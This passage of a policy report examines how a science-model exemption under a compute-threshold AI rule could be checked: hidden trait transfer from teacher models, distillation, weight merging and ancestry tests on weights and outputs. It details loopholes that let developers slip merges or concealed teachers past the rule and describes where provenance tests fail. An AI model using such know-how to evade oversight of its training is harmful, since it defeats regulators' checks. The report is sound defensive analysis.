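Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not transfer between different models, for example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Follow-ups from 2026 qualify this finding. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

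Tang and colleagues ran many variations of the experiment to separate the things that two models can share. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
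| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

So shared starting weights aren't necessary, but without them the effect was usually very small. All the students in the table had already learned from large amounts of text, so the results don't directly apply to a student that starts from random weights.

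Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute that the effect matters much in practice and attribute it to low-rank adapters. In their experiments, it disappeared when every weight could change, and it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full training in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did find one, but in a model with 160 million parameters. Training from random weights changes all of them, so the full-training results are the closest comparison, and the results from models of realistic size give little cause for concern about hidden traits.

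### Transfer of a trait and transfer of capability

A preference for cats is a small change to a model that can already talk about cats. Programming or planning an experiment depends on many skills together, so evidence that preferences transfer does not show that these abilities also transfer.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, came closest to testing capability. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, removing anything about counting or spelling. Training a student from the same base model on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. When they limited both models' adapters to the attention layers, the student reached 59.8%. A control student trained on answers from the unmodified model stayed at 26.6%.

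They also tested a skill the student lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. A student trained on unrelated text explained 38%, but only when it was trained to match the teacher's 32 highest probabilities at each position. A simple linear formula explained 27%. A student trained on the text alone learned the correct format for answers but explained none of the variation.

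The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a different model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B on the Qwen teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so the model could learn the task. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but do not claim to know how much of it occurs in commercial training.

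A student that matches only a narrow set of its teacher's outputs can miss most of what the teacher learned. Zhang and Chen tested this with a teacher that had a hidden flaw in classifying clothing and a student that matched only its outputs for handwritten digits. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the flaw. A very small network of another kind passed on about 41% of it, and larger versions passed on less.

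None of these experiments started a student from random weights, trained it on purely scientific output from a general model, and then tested it on language or code. Researchers could test more cleanly what a teacher passes on by training a language model only on books printed up to 1900, then tuning it on a modern model's conversations with every reference to anything later removed. If it could then describe penicillin, discovered in 1928, the knowledge would almost certainly have come from the teacher.

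For a science exemption, the visible content of the teacher's text is a greater concern than hidden signals. A trillion tokens of English prose about proteins would teach a student model English, how to follow an argument and probably some arithmetic, yet a data inventory could list all of that text as biology. The student would learn far less outside biology from amino acid sequences generated by the same teacher.

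### How much moves through a public interface

The largest cases of distillation without access to weights involve commercial models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects reports from US developers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models without authorization. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. In one case, a network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

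By the usual estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 0.7 to 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The lower end of that range is below the approval threshold in the MIRI draft.

CNAS considers the practice a strategic threat and argues that well-funded companies wouldn't continue it if they didn't benefit. It also cites measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved models' scores on particular tests. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to tune its R1 model on example answers. CNAS writes that the tokens obtained would exceed this by "orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many, which is closer to one order of magnitude.

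The danger may be overstated, since little has been measured. CNAS itself acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can directly calculate the gain from distillation. Doing so would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS also notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on useful skills. The amount of distilled data also leaves room for doubt, since 150 to 400 billion tokens is only 1 to 3% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.

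The dispute is about companies that already had strong general models. These companies used distilled text to supplement trillions of tokens of other training data. The dispute therefore gives little indication of how much a declared model would learn if it started from random weights and a general model, acting as teacher, wrote all its training text.

### The compute that the student's run leaves out

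A teacher that writes text doesn't adjust its weights, so it uses only 2 of the usual 6 FLOP per active weight for each token. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, and a randomly initialized student with 8 billion parameters trains on them once:

Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

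Generating the text with the teacher takes almost 17 times as much compute as training on it. The real ratio would be higher, because the teacher also has to process prompts and developers discard some of its output. Matching probabilities on existing sequences takes about the same amount of compute, since the teacher must still process every token.

If the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 750 times as much as the student's run. A later section discusses whether a rule should count any of this compute.

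Generating tokens on this scale leaves records. A trillion tokens would cost $10 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, so a developer who bought them should have invoices. A developer who ran an open model on its own chips would have used those chips for longer than training the student alone would take.

### Where teachers enter scientific data

General models can write the captions, annotations and questions that accompany scientific data. Evolla, a model from Westlake University in China that answers questions about proteins, is worth checking for this because its developers trained it on 546 million AI-generated question-answer pairs, containing about 150 billion tokens. The pairs would all pass a rule based on subject matter because each concerns a protein, but they are also a very large body of machine-written English. Evolla's text-writing component is a version of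 Llama 3, so the model would also fail a check of its starting weights.

A student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone, because the solutions include the intermediate reasoning. Narayanan and colleagues trained ether0, the chemistry model in the previous section, on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about chemistry problems before having it practice on such problems itself. DeepSeek-R1 is a general model, and a student model can learn from its reasoning how to break down a problem or check a result, which is useful well beyond chemistry.

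A general model can also select data without writing any. CNAS lists data cleaning among the uses of a stronger model, alongside synthetic data, reasoning and grading. If a developer uses a general model to remove low-quality papers from a collection of human-written ones, the model only decides which papers to keep, so much less of its ability can pass to the student than if it had written the training text.

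In grading, the student produces answers, a general model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a grader's hidden traits can pass to the student through the scores. Their students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a grader built from the same base model but made to favor one animal. The students' preferences shifted slightly toward that animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. Kim and Choi detected no shift with graders from a different model family. Hidden traits are therefore a minor concern when a chatbot grades an unrelated protein model. The student can still gain some of the grader's knowledge by learning which answers it accepts, but a score contains far less information than a page of text.

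A rule against all machine-made data would also exclude useful models trained without any help from a general model. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its 2021 model for predicting protein structures, partly on its own predictions. The team first trained a network on laboratory-measured structures and used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other protein sequences. They kept the confident predictions, then trained the same design from scratch on these and the measured structures. Since the teacher had learned only from protein data, it had no knowledge of language or code to pass on. The rule should therefore depend on where the teacher's abilities came from, and allow machine-made data from a narrow teacher.

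### What to ask for

| Possible use of a general model | What a data inventory may list | What the checker should request |
|---|---|---|
| Writing captions, annotations or questions | Scientific text | The model's exact release, its prompts, and samples of its raw output |
| Writing worked solutions | Solved problems | The same, with the original problems and any human solutions |
| Selecting or cleaning data | Human-written text only | The selection code, and the data before and after |
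| Grading the student's answers | Prompts, or nothing | The grader's weights or release, its instructions and its scores |
| Supplying probabilities | Real scientific sequences | The loss function, the student's vocabulary and any saved probabilities |

The checker also needs to know each teacher's lineage, as with a starting checkpoint. A protein annotator that produces only short functional labels might still have started from a chatbot's weights.

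Some developers will not know which of their data came from a model. UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, includes protein names predicted by ProtNLM, a Google language model, alongside names assigned by human curators, and a developer who downloads the database gets both. The declaration should therefore separate data whose origin the developer has checked from data whose origin it has not. If a developer conceals a teacher, its inventory won't help, and the checker has to rely on computing records, payments and the tests of weights and outputs described in a later section.

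## Check whether other weights were merged in after training

The checks on starting weights and teachers cover a model up to its last training step. A developer can still merge it with another model afterward by computing new weights from those of both models. This is routine in some fields. For example, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical language models, trains a general chat model on clinical text and then merges the result with the original chat model so that it still follows instructions.

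### Averages and task vectors

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If w_S stands for the weights of a science model and w_G for those of a general model, the merged weights are

w_M = (1 − α) × w_S + α × w_G

where α, between 0 and 1, is the general model's share. The formula applies to each weight separately, so both models need the same number of layers with the same dimensions.

Task arithmetic works with the changes that training made to a base model. Yang, Zhang and Sathe (2024), in *SUPERMERGE*, set it out for two models fine-tuned from the same base. Each has a task vector, which is its weights minus the base weights:

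τ = w_fine-tuned − w_base

The merged model is the base plus both task vectors, multiplied by a scaling factor s:

w_M = w_base + s × (τ_S + τ_G)

A developer can also add the general model's task vector directly to the science model, which gives w_S + s × τ_G. The following example has three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Science model | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.9 |
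| Chat model | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Science task vector | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Chat task vector | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Equal average | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| Task arithmetic, s = 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.7 |

The equal average keeps half of each change. Task arithmetic with s = 1 keeps each change in full, so the merged model has the science model's first weight and the chat model's second weight. The third weight changed in opposite directions in the two models, so those changes partly cancel.

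Two common refinements, TIES and DARE, are meant to reduce such conflicts. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only the side with the larger average, which here would set the third weight to −0.9. DARE sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so the overall size of the change stays about the same.

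These methods need no training, but the result depends on s. When Yang, Zhang and Sathe merged models for 11 language tasks, DARE did best at s = 0.3 and much worse at lower or higher values. Developers therefore usually try several values and keep the one with the best test scores. This selection step matters for the legal definition below.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging two models' weights only makes sense if weights in the same position have the same function in both models. This is usually close to true for models fine-tuned from the same base, because fine-tuning adjusts neurons that already have their functions. *Merge++* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2026) names a shared pretrained starting point as the only requirement for merging.

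Models that started from different random numbers don't share a common order of neurons. For example, a network might have two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron passes on the first input if it is positive and otherwise gives zero, and the second neuron does the same with the second input. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so inputs of 3 and 1 give 2. A second network with the same two neurons in the opposite order gives the same output for every input. Averaging the two networks' weights gives each neuron half of each input. Each neuron's weight in the output becomes the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

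A layer with 512 neurons has more than 10^1,000 possible orders, so two independent training runs will practically never arrive at the same one.

The attention layers of language models have a further ambiguity. They multiply two blocks of weights, called queries and keys, to decide how strongly each token should draw on the others. If one model's query weights are 10 times as large as another's and its key weights are a tenth as large, the products are identical. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show that averaging the blocks separately multiplies the attention scores by

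(1 + c) × (1 + 1/c) / 4

where c is the ratio between the two models' query weights. For c = 10 the averaged scores are about three times too large.

Researchers measure the damage as a loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and record how far the error rises above the level they would expect from the errors of the two original models. If the barrier is high, the models in the middle of the line are useless even when both originals are good.

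### How far the alignment of unrelated models has come

The order of neurons is arbitrary, so a developer can try reordering one model's neurons to match the other's before averaging. Li and Shen (2026) took this furthest for language models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They also learned rotations and rescalings that bring the models' weights closer together without changing either model's outputs. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

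| Pair of models | Perplexity of the originals | Plain average | Average after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 15.7 and 15.0 | 27,900 | 26.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 10.8 and 11.6 | 30,600 | 51.8 |

The plain averages are useless. Alignment repairs most of the damage, but perplexity understates the damage that remains. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, an original Pythia model scored 83.9%, the plain average 35.5% and the aligned average 64.4%. On a two-choice test of physical common sense, the score fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This was a fairly easy case for merging, because the two Pythia models were trained on almost the same text, with duplicates removed for one of them. Li and Shen think a larger alignment budget might preserve more.

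The method also needs models with compatible designs, dimensions and vocabularies. A protein model with a vocabulary of 20 amino acids isn't compatible with a chatbot that has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, had more success with small image networks that had learned different things. One network had trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and the other on the remaining five. They looked for an order in which each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other's signals, so that both computations can run side by side in one network, and then added the weights. With a network 16 times the usual width, the merged model classified 83.25% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.51% for running both originals and averaging their outputs. Making the two sets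 of weights as similar as possible, which is what most alignment methods try to do, gave worse results than no alignment.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to joining a science model to an unrelated general one, because the two networks had separate skills and the merged network kept both. But the two networks processed small photographs of the same size, and Ito and colleagues leave language models to future work.

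Another approach works on models that don't share a design. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a large and a small language model on the same small set of inputs and records how strongly each neuron responds. It matches neurons whose responses rise and fall together, uses the matches to translate the large model's weights into the small model's layout, and replaces only the weights of the small model's most active neurons. The transferred part stays fixed during any further training. Cui and colleagues report consistent gains in Cantonese, Malaysian and Thai and in specialized fields. The method depends on the two models responding in related ways to the same inputs. This is plausible for two models of human language, but much less so for a chatbot and a model trained only on protein sequences.

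### What a working merge reveals about ancestry

For now, a developer who trained a model from random weights on scientific data alone cannot get a working model by simply averaging it with a general one. If a declared model works and turns out to have been averaged with a general model, the two most likely came from the same base, and the checker should doubt any claim that the declared model started from random weights.

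The inference is strong for a plain average of two language models, because averaging unrelated pairs raised perplexity at least 40-fold in Li and Shen's tests. It is weaker if the developer could have aligned the models before averaging them, and may weaken further as methods for doing so improve.

It also doesn't apply to models that only share a file. A developer could place two unrelated networks side by side in a larger network, with a switch that sends English to one and protein sequences to the other. The two networks wouldn't need a common ancestor, but the file would be about as large as both models together, and its layer dimensions would differ from those of the declared run.

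### Merges of scientific models with general relatives

In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured medical knowledge and a general skill, following instructions, before and after a merge. They first trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes. The resulting model, GatorTronLlama, knew more medicine but had little ability to follow instructions. They then merged it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model that Meta had made from the same base. The best merges used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line and so better preserves their overall magnitude.

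| Model | Instruction following | Average on medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama, before the merge | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Merge, interpolation setting 0.7 | 51.7% | 69.7% |

The merged model recovered nearly all of the chat model's instruction following and lost no medical accuracy. A setting of 0.4, which is closer to the clinical model, raised the medical average to 70.4%. Lyu and colleagues chose among many merges by their scores on these same tests, so gains of about one point may partly reflect that choice, but the jump from 22.4% to 51.7% is much too large to be explained that way.

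The merges also needed little computing time and no labeled examples. Nine of them took 40 minutes on one Nvidia B200 chip. Teaching GatorTronLlama to follow medical instructions by ordinary fine-tuning took 18 hours and 20 minutes on the same hardware, with 409,593 examples.

Astronomers have released merged models for general use. In *AstroMLab 3*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama-3.1-8B base model on astronomy papers, articles and textbooks, then on questions and answers. The published model, AstroSage, is 75% this astronomy model and 25% Meta's chat model. De Haan and colleagues explain that they merged in the chat model to benefit from its conversational training, which was far more extensive than an academic group could afford. A larger, 70-billion-parameter version in *AstroMLab 4* (2025) is 85% astronomy model and 15% chat model.

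The smaller AstroSage also did better on astronomy questions after the merge. To find out why, de Haan and colleagues briefly trained the unmerged model on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same answer format. It then almost matched the merged model's score on the test in that format. They concluded that the merge had passed on a general skill in answering questions, with no sign of added astronomical knowledge. Transfer of a general skill is the troubling kind for a science exemption, and a better score on a scientific test would not reveal it.

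Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) merged models after medical training and found that one based on Qwen2.5-7B got worse on two medical tests, clinical knowledge and college medicine. The average over all tests rose slightly, and the models regained only part of the instruction-following ability they had lost. *ADEPT* (2025) trained extra layers for medicine and for mathematics separately on the same Qwen3-1.7B base, then merged the two specialists by averaging those layers with equal weight. The merged model scored 60.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 57.6% for the base.

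Interference grows as developers combine more models. Pola and Balasubramanian merged versions of an image model adapted to different classification tasks. With task arithmetic, average accuracy fell from 70.0% for eight tasks to 61.2% for twenty. With the best method they tested, it fell from 85.6% to 78.5%. Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, trace part of the loss to errors that build up across layers. Merging changes the early layers' outputs, so later layers receive inputs that neither original model would have given them. In their measurements, this mismatch increased sharply with depth and was worse in the larger of two models. A developer who merges one science model with one chat model faces much less interference.

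All of these science models had a general ancestor before the merge, so GatorTronLlama and AstroSage would fail a check of their starting weights. The merge added the later training that Meta had given its chat model, including the instruction following that specialist training had eroded or never supplied. The check for merges therefore matters most where a rule allows general starting weights up to some limit, or where a developer has lied about the starting weights. The clinical and astronomy experiments measured only instruction following and question answering, so they don't show how much programming or planning ability a small share of a chat model's weights would bring back.

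### Why a merge can escape a rule about training runs

Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models equally takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or about 1.6 × 10^10 operations. The MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is more than 600 billion times higher. The merge uses no data, and a single workstation with enough memory can do it.

By the usual estimate, GatorTronLlama's clinical training took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so under the draft its developers would have needed approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors confirm that such mid-sized runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. None of these requirements would have applied to the later merge, which more than doubled the model's instruction following.

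The draft's definition of a training run is based on optimizing a model's parameters by gradient-based or other search and learning methods, so it covers some merges but not others.

| Kind of merge | Data it needs | Under the draft's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a ratio fixed in advance | None | Outside, on a plain reading |
| Best of several ratios, chosen by test scores | Test questions | Inside, though a developer could dispute it |
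| Average followed by gradient descent | A few examples, real or synthetic | Inside |
| Alignment of unrelated models by gradient descent | Ordinary text | Inside |

Lyu and colleagues tried a range of mixing ratios and looked for the best scores, which is a search in the ordinary sense, unlike taking a fixed average. The definition gives "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as an example of a training run. A mixing ratio is a hyperparameter (a setting the developer chooses), but a developer could argue that testing a dozen ratios is not large-scale. Two developers could therefore produce the same file, one by guessing a ratio of 70 to 30 and the other by testing several ratios, and only the second would have carried out a training run.

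Developers have a reason to do more than average weights, since further training can improve a merged model. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a little gradient descent after four kinds of merge and gained 9 to 20 percentage points on nine image tasks. They still saw an improvement with only one example per class. Instead of real examples, Pola and Balasubramanian used synthetic images generated from the fine-tuned models, with those models as teachers for the merged one. Either step would be a training run, but the second would add no outside data to an inventory of training data.

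Even so, classifying these merges as training runs would achieve little at the current compute threshold. Li and Shen aligned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models in 20,000 steps on about 160 million tokens. By the usual estimate, this took roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the monitoring threshold. A drafter who wants to cover merges needs a rule that applies to the finished file, regardless of how much compute went into changing it.

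### What to require

The rule should require the declared file to match the last checkpoint of the declared run, weight for weight. The quickest test is to compare the two files' cryptographic hashes. The checkpoint's hash should come from a record made when the run ended, because otherwise a developer could merge in other weights, save the result as the "final checkpoint", and pass the test.

Some honest developers will fail this test. Many convert weights to a more compact number format before release. They should hand over both files and the conversion program, so that the checker can repeat the conversion and compare the result. Others average several checkpoints from the end of the same run to get a steadier model. The rule can allow this if the developer supplies:

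- every file that went into the average, with its lineage
- the formula, the ratios and the software version
- the random seed, if the method drops changes at random as DARE does

The checker can then recompute the merge. At the speed Lyu and colleagues report, that takes less than five minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Matching the released file to the last checkpoint does not catch a merge that happened earlier. Lyu and colleagues merged their models first, then fine-tuned them on five clinical writing tasks, such as summarizing radiology reports. If a developer declared only the fine-tuning, the released file would match its last checkpoint exactly, even though the chat model's weights had already been merged in. The checker should therefore also compare hashes between every pair of consecutive training stages to confirm that each stage began with the weights the previous one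 produced.

Other people can also merge a model after its developer releases the weights. If the declared model descends from a public base such as Llama, anyone can download the matching chat model and average the two models' weights in minutes, without the developer's knowledge. A model trained from random weights has no matching public model to merge with, so requiring a random start also makes later merges by other people much harder.

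## Test ancestry from weights and outputs

The checks so far rely on files and statements from the developer, who may conceal an ancestor or not know that a downloaded checkpoint had one. In either case, the checker needs a *provenance test*, a measurement on weights or outputs that estimates whether one model derives from another.

The tests a checker can run depend on their access to the model. With the full weights, they can compare the numbers in two files. Some online services return the probability of each possible next token, and others return only text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, call these three levels white-box, gray-box and black-box access. An authority that grants exemptions can demand the weights as a condition, and it has good reason to, because comparing weights takes little compute and gives stronger evidence of copying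 than comparing outputs. Outputs matter more when the developer won't hand over the weights, or when the suspected ancestor is a teacher model.

### Why starting weights remain recognizable

Two large models that started from different random numbers have almost no similarity when compared weight by weight. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 when the lists are long and unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that samples weights at the same positions in two models. The similarity was 0.998 between a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same dimensions.

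Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why a model's starting weights can remain recognizable after long training. A language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, have arbitrary coordinates. Rotating them all in the same way and adjusting every layer to compensate would leave the outputs unchanged. Because the rotation doesn't affect the error, the gradient in that direction is zero, and training leaves the orientation roughly where the random initialization put it. The argument isn't exact for AdamW, a common training method, but Zhang and Goldstein still found clear matches after trillions of tokens of further training.

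They also trained four small models from two random seeds on two datasets, one of web pages and one of mathematics. Models matched only when they had the same seed, regardless of their data. A match therefore shows that two models share starting weights, but not that either learned from general text. If a protein model and a chatbot began from the same published random weights, the test would link them, and the protein developer could explain the match by providing the seed and the hash of the initial weights.

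### How Spanner compares two models

Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, presents a weight test for language models that may differ in size and vocabulary. It has five steps:

1. Remove arbitrary scaling between neighboring parts of the network, by combining the scaling factors with the adjacent weights so that they cancel.
2. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain. In Ritch's main benchmark, all the models shared 13,081 tokens.
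3. Describe each layer by tables with one row and one column per shared token. Spanner multiplies the layer's weight matrices together and adds up the results over all neurons, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. It then converts the result into tokens. One such table is T = E × F × Uᵀ, where E holds the tokens' input embeddings, F the layer's combined weights and U the tokens' output embeddings. Each entry measures how strongly the layer's response to one token favors another.
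4. Compress each table, which can have over 170 million entries, into 16,384 numbers, and join the numbers for each layer into one long list.
5. Compare the spans of the two models' lists. The span of a set of lists is everything that can be made by scaling them and adding them together.

The distance D is an angle:

cos D = overlap / √(r_A × r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the numbers of independent lists in models A and B. The overlap equals r_A (which is then the same as r_B) if the two spans are identical, and zero if they are at right angles. D therefore runs from 0 for models with the same span to π/2 (about 1.571) for unrelated models.

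For example, Ritch deleted 4 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The 24 remaining layers lie within the original span, so cos D = 24 / √(28 × 24) = 0.926 and D = 0.388. The measured distance matched this prediction to five decimal places. Duplicating or reordering layers leaves the span, and therefore the distance, unchanged.

Ritch measured many kinds of related and unrelated models:

| Pair | Distance D |
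|---|---|
| Copy compressed to 8 bits per weight | 0.020 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent, median of 59 | 0.141 |
| Equal merge and each of its two parents | 0.143 to 0.146 |
| Copy compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.258 |
| DARE merge and each parent, with 90% of changes dropped | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Model narrowed by pruning and its parent, median of 3 | 1.056 |
| Model after continued pretraining and its parent, median of 9 | 1.441 |
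| Independent models from different companies, median | 1.568 |

Merged models remain much closer to their parents than unrelated models are, even after DARE has discarded most of the fine-tuning changes. But distance alone can't identify a merge, because an ordinary fine-tuned model is about as far from its parent as a merge that weights its parents equally. Nor can it show which of two related models came first.

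Ritch measured accuracy on a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs assembled by the developers of AWM, another weight test. The usual score, AUROC, is here the chance that a randomly chosen related pair has a smaller distance than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Spanner scored 0.991, so it misordered about 50 of the 5,400 possible combinations of one related and one unrelated pair. AWM scored 1.000, but its developers chose the pairs, and it works only on models with the same vocabulary.

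Spanner is much cheaper than AWM. Ritch estimates that comparing each of 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with all the others takes about 17 hours on one rented chip, excluding download time, and costs $30. AWM would take 86 days and cost $3,704. An authority with the weights could therefore use Spanner to screen every declared model against a long list of general ones at little cost.

### Long training can hide a parent

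Spanner recognized 58 of the 60 related pairs at a cutoff that allowed at most 1% false alarms. One of its two misses was probably an error in the benchmark, which listed Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of a model whose documentation lists a different parent.

The other miss was a real parent and child, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Meta made the smaller model by pruning the larger one (removing parts of the network) and then training what was left at length by distillation. Spanner measured a distance of 1.565 between them, almost the same as the 1.568 typical of unrelated models. In another of Ritch's comparisons, which used a different set of shared tokens, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was also 1.565 from Gemma-2-2B-it, a Google model. A cutoff loose enough to catch the Llama pair would therefore flag many unrelated models.

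Pruning alone produced distances of around 1.06, so the long training afterward probably accounts for much of the rest. Ritch saw a similar effect in two training runs of Pythia-410M that started from identical weights and used nearly identical text, one with duplicates removed. The distance between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, after 143,000.

This is a serious weakness for checking a science exemption. A long scientific run from a general checkpoint is a form of continued pretraining, for which the median distance was already 1.441. If a developer trained a general model on a trillion tokens of protein sequence, Spanner might be unable to distinguish the result from an unrelated model.

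Zhang and Goldstein's test, MDIR, did link Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B in a comparison of 25 models. It takes the embeddings of the tokens two models share and finds the rotation that best turns one set into the other. It then looks for a one-to-one matching between the positions in the two models' embedding lists that agrees with this rotation. The agreement score, c, equals the list length n if the models are identical. The probability of reaching this score by chance is approximately

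p = n! × exp(−c² / 2)

The factor n! is the number of possible matchings, and it corrects for picking the best one. If n is 896, the formula gives a probability below 1 only when c exceeds about 102.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a case similar to the replaced vocabularies discussed earlier. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, discarded all its embeddings, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion tokens of web text. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test found no match. After 3.3 billion tokens it found a clear match, and by the end of training c was 325.9, which gives a probability of about 1 in 10^20,806. The new embeddings had taken on the orientation that the old inner layers required.

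The test can produce such extreme probabilities because it compares very long lists of numbers. They rule out coincidence under the test's assumptions, but not a mislabeled file or a shared random seed.

### Reading a merge back from the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can also estimate how much of each parent a merged model contains. The weighted sum behind a simple merge also holds for any sample of the weights, so the tool can work from small samples. It compares the models' task vectors and finds the mixture that fits best:

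merged − base ≈ β_S × (science − base) + β_G × (general − base)

In the three-weight example from the previous section, the equal average differs from the base by 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The science model differs by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the chat model by 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The first weight gives β_S = 0.5 and the second gives β_G = 0.5. Both values also fit the third weight, since 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1.

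Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, because two of the parent models were very similar and DARE had added random variation.

The calculation needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model and listed only more distant ancestors, the tool gave one of these ancestors a share of 0.44, although nobody had merged it in directly. A checker can use the method to confirm a developer's declared recipe, but should be cautious about using it to reconstruct a recipe from an incomplete list.

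### Tests that use only outputs

A checker with only query access needs to find some behavior that a descendant inherits and an unrelated model is unlikely to share. Similar answers are not enough, because research cited by Zhang and Goldstein shows that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

#### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which the suspected ancestor saw its training data to test ancestry. This order is useful because language models tend to remember recent examples slightly better than older ones. "Palimpsestic" refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain under the new text.

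The checker takes passages from the suspected ancestor's training data and measures the probability the declared model assigns to each one. They then calculate the correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the ancestor saw the passages. If the ancestor's developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would assign higher probabilities to later passages only by chance, even if it trained on the same text. The checker can therefore calculate the exact probability of a false alarm.

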